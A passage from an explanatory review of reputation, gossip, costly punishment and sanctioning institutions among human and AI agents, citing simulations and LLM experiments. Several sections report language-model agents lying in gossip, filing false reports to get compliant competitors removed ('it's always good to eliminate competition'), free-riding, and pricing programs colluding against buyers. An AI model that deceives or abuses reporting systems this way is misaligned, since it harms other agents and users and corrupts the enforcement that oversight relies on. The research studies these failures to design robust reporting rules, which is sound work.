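Zhu and colleagues class the last four models in the table as reasoning models and the others as chat models. They conclude that reasoning models cooperate when it benefits them, whereas chat models often cooperate even when it doesn't benefit them. This qualifies the claim from other experiments that reasoning models tend to free-ride. The two groups' behavior overlaps, however, since two chat models also stopped giving when they knew which round was last. With a discount factor of 0.1, below the threshold, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner never gave and o4-mini gave in 1% of rounds, but Kimi-K2 still gave in 52%.

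In the tests with 1s and 0s, cooperation fell sharply in most models when the signals had no agreed meaning, for example from 98% to 20% in o4-mini. When all agents knew that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning, four models still gave less than they had with written gossip. But these averages are uncertain (the standard error on Qwen's 69% is 24 percentage points), so they are weak evidence that written messages work better than signals with a clear meaning. Much of the advantage of words may come from language models already agreeing on how to interpret them.

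The benefit of gossip also varied with the game. When both partners decided at the same time whether to give, LLaMA 4 Maverick gave only 17% of the time with gossip and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 23%. In a simulated market where buyers published reviews, sellers running on DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner offered high quality 99% of the time, compared with 11% without reviews. Sellers running on GPT-4o Mini did so 13% of the time with reviews and 0% without.

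Zhu and colleagues also added a greedy agent that never gave and never posted messages. The other agents gave to it less often as reports of its refusals accumulated. In a harder test, two agents refused everyone, praised each other and falsely criticised the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the two colluders.

### Learning reputation from reward

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about gossip and reputation, but an agent that learns only from reward has no such background. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) describes why learning is difficult for such an agent. If A refuses to give to B, A benefits immediately. The loss comes later and through other agents, when B gives A a bad rating and C, having seen the rating, gives A less. Many other events affect A's rewards in the meantime. Standard training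 methods have to find the connection from those rewards alone, and they often produce an agent that treats everyone the same.

Lin and colleagues have the agent calculate the connection instead:

1. The agent observes the others' gifts and ratings, and fits a model of how each of them gives and rates.
2. It replays recorded sequences of meetings, using these models in place of the other agents.
3. It calculates how a small change in its own conduct would alter later ratings, later gifts and its total payoff. It then changes its strategy in the direction that raises the payoff, and repeats the process.

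Gifts and ratings can take any value from 0 to 1. For a single chain from A's gift to the next gift A receives, ignoring other effects, the change in payoff per unit given is:

−*c* + *b* × (change in rating per unit given) × (change in reputation per unit of rating) × (change in the next gift per unit of reputation)

If *c* is 1, *b* is 3 and the three changes are 1, 0.5 and 1, the result is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so A gains by giving more. The full calculation adds up all such chains, including those through third parties.

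In the main test, the learner faced one opponent that gave more when both partners had good reputations, and one that never gave. It learned whom to serve and how to rate others, and reached 99% of the reference payoff for full cooperation. Two standard methods learned to give almost nothing to anyone. When no agent could serve the same partner twice, which removed direct reciprocity, the learner's payoff fell to 79% of the reference. It still chose whom to serve by reputation, but rated everyone the same.

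These tests had only one learner, and some of its opponents already responded to reputation. The results therefore show that a newcomer can learn to fit into an existing reputation system, but not that a population can create one by learning alone. Lin and colleagues cite a study by Anastassacos and colleagues (2021) in which cooperation emerged among reward-trained agents only when the researchers added agents with fixed strategies or gave the learners an extra reward.

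### Lies, exclusion and new names

Language-model agents sometimes publish false gossip. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused. Another, running on Qwen3-235B, accused a donor of refusing when the donor had given, and advised others not to give to that donor.

Lies did more damage when donors could also publicly report their own actions. Cooperation fell from 94% to 15% in LLaMA 4 Maverick, from 73% to 22% in Kimi-K2 and from 69% to 0% in Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-235B's agents reported their own actions truthfully in only 36% of rounds. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner continued to cooperate fully and never lied. Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip still works for most models, based on five of the eight.

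The agents reportedly resisted false gossip by checking it against their own experience. Since no pair met twice, A's experience of B could not help A decide whether to serve B later, but it could help A decide whom to believe. If D falsely accuses A, for example, A has reason to doubt what D writes about others. This works as long as most reports are honest. The test had only two colluders, but an owner who can run a hundred copies of an agent could outnumber the honest reporters. One response is to score the reliability of agents that report breaches, which requires an institution to keep the scores.

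A false report can also exclude an innocent agent. Zhu and colleagues warn that people could exploit gossip systems to ostracise others unfairly. The harm depends on the rule for judging. Under the strategy in their proof, the accused receives no further service after one false report. Under the leading eight, the accused can regain its good reputation by serving one good agent, although it is still penalised for a fault it did not commit.

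In Nowak and Sigmund's model, newcomers have a score of 0, and agents following any cooperative strategy help them. An agent with a score of −1 can therefore receive services again by returning under a new name. It gains nothing by doing this if the other agents follow one of the leading eight and treat newcomers as bad. It would then have to serve a good agent before it could count on help, just as it would under its old name. However, honest newcomers would have to meet the same requirement.

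Universal withholding remains an equilibrium even when gossip is honest and names are permanent. If nobody gives, no matter what the log contains, an agent that starts giving gives something up each time and gets nothing back. Wei and colleagues find the same for groups under any norm.

A group can also get stuck with almost everyone bad even when its members follow a cooperative strategy. This happens under 12 of the 128 robust norms if the group starts with too few good agents, because bad agents have little chance to redeem themselves when good partners are rare. A designer could start the society with enough agents that already give to partners in good standing, but the designer of an open society may not control who the first members are.

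## Punishing rule-breakers at one's own cost

Agents can respond to a bad reputation by refusing to help, but in a common pool this hurts contributors as well as free-riders. Costly punishment lets an agent single out a free-rider, giving up something of its own to make that free-rider lose a larger amount.

### Six tokens against a gain of 15.4

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a public goods game with this option for seven language-model agents. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a pool with a multiplier of 1.6. If all seven use the same pool, and A contributes *c* tokens out of a total of *C*, A ends up with

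20 − *c* + 1.6*C*/7

Each token that A contributes returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to A. If everyone contributes everything, each agent gets 32. If A alone withholds, A gets 47.4, a gain of 15.4, and the other six get 27.4 each, a loss of 4.6.

After seeing the contributions, an agent can pay 1 token to take 3 from another. If each of the six contributors spends 1 token to punish A, A loses 18 and finishes with 29.4, which is 2.6 less than it would have had by contributing. If only five do so, A loses 15 and still finishes with 0.4 more than it would have had by contributing.

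Suppose A contributes in the next round because it lost 18. Each of the other six then gains 4.6. If they split the cost of punishing A, each pays 1. But if B pays for all six tokens, it spends 6 to gain 4.6, while the other five gain 4.6 without paying. If A contributes for two rounds, B comes out ahead but still does worse than the five that paid nothing. Each agent would therefore prefer another agent to do the punishing.

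Second-order free-riders enjoy the order that punishment brings but leave the punishing to others. Price, Cosmides and Tooby (2002) note that providing punishment is itself a public good. Henrich and Boyd (2001) conclude that agents who contribute but never punish can exploit those who do both. Punishment can therefore solve the original dilemma, but it creates another among the punishers.

### The norms game and its collapse

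Robert Axelrod, who ran the prisoner's dilemma tournaments, studied this second dilemma in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). The strategy of each of his 20 simulated agents consists of two numbers. Boldness determines how much risk of being seen the agent will accept when it breaks the norm. Vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a breach it has seen. Both can take eight values, from 0/7 to 7/7, and start at random. A generation runs as follows:

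1. Each agent gets four opportunities to defect, for example by cheating in an exam. Each opportunity comes with a known chance *S*, drawn at random between 0 and 1, that any given agent will see the defection.
2. The agent defects if *S* is lower than its boldness. It gains 3, and each of the other 19 agents loses 1.
3. Each agent that sees the defection decides whether to punish, according to its vengefulness. Punishing costs 2 and takes 9 from the defector.
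4. Agents with about average scores leave one copy of themselves. Those at least one standard deviation above the average leave two, and those as far below it leave none. The population stays at 20, and a little more than one random change per generation introduces new strategies.

Axelrod works through the score of one agent, Lee, with a boldness of 2/7 and a vengefulness of 4/7:

| Event | Payoff each time | Times | Total |
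|---|---|---|---|
| Lee defects | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Another agent punishes Lee | −9 | 1 | −9 |
| Other agents defect | −1 | 36 | −36 |
| Lee punishes a defector | −2 | 9 | −18 |
| **Score** | | | **−60** |

If Lee had never punished anyone, its score would have been −42. The 36 defections had already happened, so Lee's nine punishments did not reduce the harm from them. Any benefit from deterring later defections would have gone to all 20 agents, including those that never punished.

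Five runs of 100 generations ended in three different ways. In one run, agents were moderately vengeful and hardly ever bold. In two, they had low levels of both boldness and vengefulness. In the other two, they were very bold and almost never punished anyone. To find a common pattern, Axelrod pooled all 500 generations and looked at how populations with similar average boldness and vengefulness changed from one generation to the next.

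Boldness falls first. Average boldness and vengefulness both start near one half, so a defection that each of the 19 other agents has an even chance of seeing draws 19 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 4.75 punishments on average, a loss of about 43 points for a gain of 3. Once few agents defect, vengefulness also declines, because an agent still loses points whenever it punishes a defection and gains nothing in return. Eventually so few agents punish that defecting is safe, and boldness rises again. The runs had ended at different points along this path to the norm's collapse.

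### Punishing those who do not punish

Axelrod's remedy is a metanorm, a norm of punishing agents who don't punish a breach. If Lee sees a defection and doesn't punish it, each of the 18 other agents (all except Lee and the defector) has the same chance *S* of noticing. Any agent that notices may punish Lee, who then loses 9 points while the punisher loses 2.

This changes Lee's calculation. If *S* and the others' vengefulness are both one half, Lee loses 2 by punishing the defector, but an expected 18 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 9 = 40.5 by letting the defection go. Lee punishes to protect itself, and so does everyone else, which makes defection unprofitable. In all five runs of this version, vengefulness rose to very high levels, boldness fell, and the norm became established. The norm still collapsed if the population started with too little vengefulness.

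Punishing a non-punisher also lowers the punisher's payoff by 2, so the argument seems only to move the problem up a level. Axelrod avoids this problem by giving each agent a single level of vengefulness that governs both kinds of punishment. An agent can't avoid the second loss by punishing defectors while sparing those who tolerate them. He acknowledges that without this link, agents could stop punishing non-punishers and then have no reason to punish defectors. He guesses that people who are angered by a breach also tend to be angered by those who tolerate it, but calls the idea speculative. The link is even less certain among artificial agents, since a programmer can set the two tendencies separately.

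### What a million generations showed

Computers in 1986 were too slow to test the result thoroughly. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both games and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations. In the original norms game, the norm almost always collapsed, as Axelrod had concluded. With the metanorm, the norm was in place in nearly every run after 100 generations, when Axelrod's runs had stopped, but it usually collapsed over much longer periods.

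The norm fails because it deters defection so effectively. Galan and Izquierdo calculate that, when everyone is fully vengeful, the stable level of boldness is 4/169, or about 2.4%. A defector gains 3 and every other agent loses 1, which puts the defector 4 points ahead. If all 19 others see and punish it, it loses 171 and each punisher loses 2, so the punishment sets it back 169 points relative to each of them. Defection therefore gives an agent an advantage only when *S*, the chance that any given agent sees it, is below 4/169.

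At that level, defections are very rare and hard to see. An agent that ignores one is unlikely to be caught, so agents no longer gain by punishing. For long stretches nobody defects, and every agent has the same score however vengeful it is. Vengefulness then drifts up or down by chance as agents are copied. If it is low when a bold agent appears, there are too few punishers to stop boldness from spreading.

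Small changes to the model also changed the outcome:

| Change to the metanorms game | Result over the long run |
|---|---|
| None | The norm takes hold, then usually collapses |
| Random changes one tenth as frequent | It collapses sooner and tends to stay collapsed |
| Punishing a non-punisher costs 0.2 and takes 0.9 | It collapses quickly |
| Defecting brings 10 instead of 3 | It holds in almost all runs |
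| Agents are drawn in pairs and the higher scorer is copied | It collapses quickly and almost always |

Galan and Izquierdo think the weaker penalty for agents who fail to punish is more realistic. In the original game, an agent can gain at most 3 from defecting in a round but could in principle lose 3,078 for failing to punish. People may complain about a colleague who is late for a meeting, but they seldom complain as much about those who let the lateness pass.

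Surprisingly, a larger temptation to defect helps sustain punishment. When defection brings a payoff of 10, agents defect a little more often, which gives the others more occasions to catch anyone who fails to punish. A designer might be able to get the same effect by staging occasional breaches, though these simulations did not try that.

A generation in the model is one round of copying successful strategies. Software agents could do that many times a day, so results over a million generations may be relevant to them. The simulations give a designer little reason to expect that an established metanorm will last without further support.

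### How people punish

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that, contrary to theory, participants punished free-riders heavily even though doing so was costly and brought the punishers no material benefit. Free-riders received more punishment the further they fell below the group's standard. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses human benchmark figures in which average contributions in the last round were 3.0 tokens out of 20 without punishment and 15.2 with it.

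People also choose to join groups where punishment is possible. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues (2006) in which participants could join a group with sanctions or one without. They preferred the group without sanctions at first, but by the final periods 92.9% had joined the group with sanctions. Average contributions were 18.3 tokens out of 20.

Some people, however, punish those who contribute a lot. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same game in several societies and found that the frequency of this antisocial punishment varied between them. One explanation Teo gives is that free-riders retaliate against cooperators who punished them. Where antisocial punishment is common, high contributors risk being punished too, and sanctions become much less effective at discouraging free-riding.

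### Punishment can enforce a harmful rule

Punishment can enforce a bad rule as well as a good one. Suppose the seven agents in the token game have a rule that everyone must destroy 5 tokens each round. An agent that refuses saves 5 tokens, but if each of the others spends one token on punishing it, it loses 18. If they also punish anyone who doesn't help punish, each agent does best by destroying its tokens and punishing those who don't. All seven would be better off without the rule, but the first agent to ignore it would be punished.

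According to Anagnou and Salge's summary, Boyd and Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group, whatever its other consequences. Which behaviour becomes established depends on accidents of history, so different groups end up enforcing different customs.

Axelrod's example of a metanorm comes from a lynching in Texas in 1930, where someone knocked a bystander down with a bottle when he remarked that the burning of the courthouse was a shame. Axelrod also simulated two groups whose members could hurt and punish only members of the other group. The stronger group had 20 members, who each lost 3 when punished, and the weaker had 10, who each lost 9. The stronger group's advantages helped it only when there was a metanorm. Without one, even its members left the punishing to others, and both groups became bold.

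Artificial agents have learned to enforce a harmful pattern without being told to. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Calvano and colleagues (2020) in which pricing programs learned from reward in a simulated market. The programs came to keep prices above the competitive level and responded to a price cut with a temporary price war. This punishment sustained cooperation among the sellers at the buyers' expense. The prices the programs settled on differed across 1,000 runs with identical settings.

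### Language models that punish the punishers

Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, gave a version of the norms game to seven agents running on GPT-4. Each agent either took a test, for a score of about 50, or cheated, for about 30 points more. All the agents then learned the scores and who had cheated. In the discussion that followed, a speaker could give up 20 points to take 90 from another agent. These amounts are ten times Axelrod's. Unlike in his game, however, cheating does not directly lower the other agents' scores, so they lack the reason his agents had to want the norm.

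The prompts also told each agent how bold and vengeful to be, on a scale up to 7. Agents high on both traits punished most often, and those low on either consistently punished little. The ten runs with groups high on both traits still varied widely. In one run everyone punished one another, and in two nobody punished anyone.

According to the paper's abstract, the agents formed metanorms against those who fail to punish cheating, but the results describe agents punishing those who did punish it. In two runs, almost every agent had cheated, and other agents punished those who punished cheating, on the grounds that they were disrupting order. In two more, an honest agent punished a cheater and a second cheater retaliated, reasoning that it should protect agents with the same strategy. Horiguchi and colleagues call this a type of metanorm. It regulates punishment, but it protects cheating, whereas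 Axelrod's metanorm protects the rule against cheating. These runs are better evidence for Boyd and Richerson's point that punishment can uphold any established behaviour.

In another test, successful agents passed on their traits for 40 generations. Average boldness and vengefulness circled around intermediate values, and punishment rose and then settled. When agents instead inherited short written descriptions of a personality, cheaters quickly disappeared in two of five trials, but another trial ended with many. None of this shows that a norm would last, since a norm can look secure after 100 generations, as Axelrod's metanorm did, and still collapse later.

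### Models that reward instead

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no personality and didn't tell them what to aim for. In each of 15 rounds, the agents chose between a group with sanctions and one without, as in the human experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. Members of the group with sanctions could spend up to 20 further tokens on punishing or rewarding one another, and kept what they didn't spend. A reward cost the giver 1 token and gave the recipient 1. The agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round, so they couldn't build a reputation or repay a particular partner.

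| | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share of choices for the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final periods) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
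| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Llama-3.3-70B matched people's contributions, but like every other model it rewarded more often than it punished, while people punished more often than they rewarded. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt whether the models understand deterrence, and think the models' heavier use of rewards may make cooperation less stable.

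The payoffs suggest that rewards could have been large enough to make contributing worthwhile. With Llama's contributions and no sanctions, each agent would have earned about 51 tokens per round, but the actual average was 46.8. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so the loss must come from punishment. Each token spent on punishment removes 4 in total, so each agent spent about one per round. If the 0.06 ratio of punishment to rewards applies to tokens, each agent also gave away about 18 tokens per round in rewards. That is more than the 15.4 an agent saves by withholding, so contributing would leave an agent better off as long as the rewards went mainly to contributors.

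A system of rewards is expensive to maintain because agents have to pay them every round, whereas the threat of punishment costs nothing while everyone complies. An agent that contributed fully but gave no rewards would be about 18 tokens ahead of the others, at least until they noticed. GPT-4o's agents, which almost never punished, contributed less than Llama's but earned slightly more, at 48.1 tokens per round.

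### Does reasoning make models free-ride?

The reasoning models, in the last five rows of the table, all contributed less than the four conventional ones. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning leads models to make choices that are rational for the individual but bad for the group. o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions, while none of the conventional models ever contributed so little. Its stated reason was that, without sanctions, it would earn most by contributing nothing. Teo cites a similar finding by Li and Shirado (2025) about reasoning and public goods.

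A rival explanation is that reasoning models follow incentives and contribute when doing so raises their payoff. The gossip experiments by Zhu and colleagues support this, since reasoning models began to give once refusing had consequences. O1-mini's explanation also fits, because withholding brings the higher payoff in a group without sanctions. Anagnou and Salge add that the prompts named the public goods game and explained its payoffs, although they set no goal. A model would probably recognise the game and its textbook answer from its training data.

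Incentives don't fully explain the agents' behavior, however. Seven agents that all contribute in the group with sanctions earn 52 tokens each, compared with 40 if nobody contributes. An agent that cared only about its own tokens would want to be in the group with the contributors. Yet o1-mini's agents increasingly left the group with sanctions, and their contributions eventually fell to nothing. Agents whose cooperation declined were more likely than cooperative ones to say they wanted to avoid complexity.

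The o3-mini results fit neither account well. At medium effort, its agents always chose the group with sanctions, never free-rode, and kept contributing about half their tokens whatever happened. Average contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6, the opposite of what one would expect if reasoning itself caused free-riding. (The high-effort figure comes from a single run, as does the one for o1-preview, and nearly 30% of decisions at high effort were to free-ride.)

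The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that some early reasoning models free-rode when little deterred them. The contrast between Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini largely persisted when the payoffs and wording of the game were changed, so it doesn't depend on one prompt. But the two models differ in many ways besides reasoning. A better test would use a single model, set punishments certain to exceed the gain from withholding, and vary only how long the model reasoned. All these runs also date from early 2025, and cooperation in two-player games has since changed sharply from one version of a model to the next.

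### Punishment of the wrong agents

Teo's working draft tests punishment on six sizes of an older model, Qwen 2.5. Four agents play ten rounds with 20 tokens each, and every token contributed to the pool returns 0.4 tokens to each agent. Afterwards, an agent can anonymously assign up to 10 punishment points to each of the others. Each point costs the giver 1 token and the target 3. The last column of the table gives the change in punishment received for each extra token contributed. A positive number means agents punished high contributors more than low contributors.

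| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Punishment per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Punishment raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered the models' at every model size. Without punishment, people's contributions fell to 3.0 by the last round, while the models' stayed between 8 and 16. There was therefore less free-riding among the models for punishment to correct, which explains part of the difference but not why their contributions went down.

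At three model sizes, the agents mainly punished high contributors, which would give any agent a reason to contribute less. But contributions also fell in the 32-billion-parameter model, which punished low contributors more, so poor targeting can't fully explain the fall. Teo attributes it to the cost of the sanctions, since calling them "fees", "deductions" or "points" instead of "punishment" made no consistent difference.

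Retaliation doesn't explain the targeting either. Agents punished in one round were about as likely as others to punish in the next. Teo suggests that the models punish the most conspicuous contributor by reflex, because the pattern was already present in the first round. It was present that early in the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, but the 7-billion model, in the first round, punished low contributors more and only later shifted to high contributors.

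Teo describes the targeting result as unstable and in need of replication. It changes direction with model size and shifts considerably with the wording. When the program that read the agents' answers couldn't interpret one, it recorded no punishment, so the true amount of punishment may be higher. The results do show that giving agents the power to punish is not enough to produce cooperation. Agents may punish the wrong targets, and punishing the right ones may not change their behaviour. Anagnou and Salge warn that a language model agent may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to change, and then carry on as before.

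## Reporting systems and institutions that impose penalties

When agents punish one another directly, each would rather leave the burden to others. An institution can take over that burden. Agents report suspected breaches, and the institution decides whether they occurred and what penalty to impose. Reporting takes little effort, so agents have less reason to ignore a breach. But the institution depends on what agents tell it, and an agent may gain by falsely reporting a rival.

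### From a breach to a penalty

Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues (2016), in *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*, divide sanctioning into four stages: detecting a breach, choosing a sanction, applying it, and monitoring its effect. They assign the work to five roles, which one agent or several may fill:

- The detector notices that an agent has broken a norm or complied with it.
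- The evaluator decides whether to respond, and how.
- The executor applies the sanction.
- The controller records the sanction and watches whether the target's conduct changes.
- The legislator revises the norms and sanctions in the light of these records.

In the main example, three neighbours with solar panels agree to supply about 350 kilowatt-hours each for a month. Their broker pays $0.05 per kilowatt-hour if they supply at least 1,000 in total, and $0.02 if they supply less. Mary neglects to service her panel and it fails, so the group sells 700 kilowatt-hours for $14 instead of 1,050 for $52.50. John has had good dealings with Mary and overlooks the lapse. Joseph has never dealt with her, so he does what people usually do in such cases and tells others that she is unreliable.

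A regulator adds a second round to the process, in which a broker can complain if a power company fails to deliver. The regulator must then establish whether the complaint is legitimate, how serious the failure was and who was responsible. It may fine the company 1% to 5% of its monthly profit, or suspend a broker from signing new contracts for up to 30 days.

Nardin and colleagues classify sanctions along six dimensions. The table applies them to the regulator's fine and to Joseph's warning:

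| Dimension | Regulator's fine | Joseph's warning to others |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose (punish, reward, incapacitate, guide or enable) | punish | punish |
| Issuer (formal or informal) | formal | informal |
| Locus (the sender itself or another agent receives it) | another | another |
| Mode (direct or indirect effect on the target) | direct | indirect |
| Polarity (positive or negative) | negative | negative |
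| Discernability (whether the target notices) | noticeable | unnoticeable |

The last dimension matters for regulation. Joseph's warning may protect other people from Mary, but if she never hears of it, she can't connect her loss of partners with the neglected panel. If she were fined, she would know that something was wrong.

### Adjusting the size of a penalty

A penalty must be large enough to make a breach unprofitable, but making it larger than necessary wastes resources. *Dynamic Sanctioning for Robust and Cost-Efficient Norm Compliance* (Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2011) simulates agents that adjust penalties over time. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, and cooperators could then penalise partners that had defected. A penalty of 3 cuts a lone defector's payoff from 5 to 2, which is less than the 3 it would have got by cooperating.

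Under the adjustment rule, agents raise the penalty by 0.1 if the number of defectors is above a tolerated level and hasn't fallen since the last step. Otherwise they lower it by 0.1. Villatoro and colleagues also compared penalties alone with penalties plus a message telling the defector it had broken a norm.

| | Penalties per step | Average size | Total cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare, fixed size | 4.87 | 5.00 | 24.4 |
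| Bare, adjusted | 2.11 | 5.16 | 10.9 |
| With message, fixed size | 1.59 | 5.00 | 7.9 |
| With message, adjusted | 1.16 | 3.70 | 4.3 |

Adjustment roughly halved the cost in both cases. With bare penalties, however, compliance rose and fell in cycles because agents lowered the penalty as defectors became rare, until defecting was worthwhile again. Messages dampened the cycle because agents that considered the norm important kept complying for a while. Populations that used messages kept cooperation high after 200 free-riders joined, whereas 100 were enough to destroy it under bare penalties.

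The advantage of messages is partly built into the model, because agents give a penalty with a message three times the weight of one without when they estimate how important the norm is. Villatoro and colleagues tuned these weights with data from research on people, so they may suit human participants, but an agent that cares only about its payoff would ignore the message. The agents also disregarded the payoff they would lose by penalising others when deciding whether to do so, so the simulations don't show which agents would accept that loss.

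The rule uses the total number of defectors rather than individual records, so a habitual offender loses no more than a first offender. It also assumes that the penalties hit actual defectors.

### Agents that report their rivals

Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt, in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, dropped that assumption. They let language-model agents report one another in three simulated environments, each lasting up to 15 rounds:

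- In the marketing environment, 16 to 64 agents advertise products on a social network. Each of 64 simulated users votes for one post per round or abstains, and an agent's reward is the number of votes it gets. The norms, adapted from Meta's advertising rules, forbid deceptive claims and discrimination, for example.
- In the chatbot environment, 16 to 64 agents compete in pairs to answer a user's request. Five simulated users choose the better answer, and the winner gets a reward of 1. The norms come from OpenAI's policies.
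- In the fishery, 4 to 20 agents share a lake that holds up to 3,000 fish, and each can catch up to 100 per round. The stock grows fastest when the lake is half full, by 225 fish a round. If it drops below 100, it collapses and nobody earns anything more. The norms call for sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches.

Half the agents in each run were meant to comply with the norms and half were not. Ye and Steinhardt produced the non-compliant half in two ways. In some runs, they fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to marketing, fishing or reports. They trained the compliant agents in these runs on the same amount of good advice and secure code. In other runs, they told agents in the prompt to win at all costs. They also used two stronger prompts, one that hinted at using the enforcement system to eliminate competitors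 and one that explicitly recommended false reports.

The first and simplest rule removed an agent for the rest of the run after a single report. Although instructed to obey the norms, the fine-tuned agents broke them more often than the compliant agents did. In the marketing and chatbot environments, they also filed far more false reports. One marketing agent reported another with a competing product, reasoning that "it's always good to eliminate competition". As a result, the rule removed compliant agents almost as fast as violators.

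Nobody had trained these agents to misuse reports, so an owner could deploy one without knowing that it would attack its competitors this way. The pattern also appeared in a second model, GPT-OSS-120B. In the marketing environment, doubling the fine-tuning data to 20,000 examples increased the number of false reports.

### Why the fishery was different

In the fishery, most of the fine-tuned agents' reports were accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the payoffs. An agent that catches 100 fish a round does much more damage to the others than one that catches 10, so even a selfish agent gains most by reporting heavy harvesters, which are also the agents that break the norms. A marketing agent, by contrast, gains when any competitor disappears, honest or not, because fewer posts compete for the same 64 votes.

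This can't be the whole explanation. Removing a moderate fisher also leaves more fish for everyone else, so a false report still benefits the agent who files it, though less. Agents told only to win at all costs did file many false reports in the fishery, and most of the population was gone within three rounds. The size of the gain also mattered less than expected for strategic agents. False reports were about as common among 16 marketing competitors as among 64, even though removing one of 16 frees a larger share of the votes. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that abuse may be worthwhile whenever it is possible, or that current models may not be sophisticated enough to adjust to the level of competition.

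### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared the simple rule with four others. All five rely on voluntary reports and use removal as the only penalty:

- Naive removes every reported agent.
- Checked has a small language model read the target's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's stated reason. It removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation.
- Backfire does the same, but removes the reporter if the model rejects the report.
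- RepVote gives each reporter a reliability score, which determines how much its reports count.
- EscRepVote also keeps scores, but lowers them by a growing amount for each further false report.

Under Checked, an agent can keep filing false reports without risk. Backfire makes false reports risky, but it treats an honest mistake as harshly as repeated lying. The two scoring rules are meant to distinguish honest mistakes from repeated lying by looking at a reporter's whole record.

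In RepVote, the reliability score is

*ρ* = (*α* + *v*)/(*α* + *β* + *v* + *f*)

where *v* is the number of the agent's reports that the checking model confirmed and *f* the number it rejected. The constants *α* and *β* set the starting score and how quickly it changes. With *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, a new agent starts at 2/3, as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one.

When an agent files a report, the model adds the agent's score to the target's suspicion total. Once the total reaches 2/3, the model checks the target, adjusts the scores of all the reporters who contributed to the total based on the result, and resets the total to 0. A new agent's score is high enough that one report from it triggers a check.

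An agent can exploit RepVote by mixing valid reports with false ones. If it files two valid reports for every false one, its score stays at 2/3. EscRepVote closes this loophole by making the first false report count *k* times, the second 2*k* times, the third 3*k* times, and so on:

*ρ* = (*α* + *v*)/(*α* + *β* + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*))

Suppose *k* is 3 and an agent has filed two valid and three false reports. The table compares the two rules with an intermediate one in which every false report counts three times:

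| | Calculation | Score | Valid reports needed to offset three false ones | Most false reports in 300 with a score of at least 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric (RepVote) | 4/(5 + 3) | 0.50 | 6 | 100 |
| Fixed penalty | 4/(5 + 9) | 0.29 | 18 | 42 |
| Escalating (EscRepVote) | 4/(5 + 18) | 0.17 | 36 | 9 |

Two reports from agents with a score of 0.50 are enough to trigger a check. With scores of 0.17, it takes four.

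Under the escalating rule, even an honest agent's score can fall toward 0. Ye and Steinhardt prove that this eventually happens to any agent with a constant share of false reports, however small. Suppose the checking model rejects one in ten of an honest agent's reports, perhaps by mistake. The agent's score is 0.36 after 100 reports and 0.06 after 1,000, compared with 0.90 under the symmetric rule. Fifteen rounds are too few for this to matter much, but a permanent institution would probably have to stop counting old mistakes.

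### Which rules removed the right agents

To score the rules, Ye and Steinhardt had a stronger model label an agent a violator if it clearly broke a norm at least once. They then compared the share of violators removed with the share of compliant agents removed as each run went on. A score of 1 is what random removal would achieve. A score of 2 means that, for the same share of compliant agents lost, a rule removed on average twice as many violators as random removal would. The table shows averages over eight runs per setting, with the best result in each row in bold:

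| Environment and type of non-compliant agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Marketing, told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, abuse hinted at | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Marketing, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
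| Chatbots, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, abuse hinted at | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
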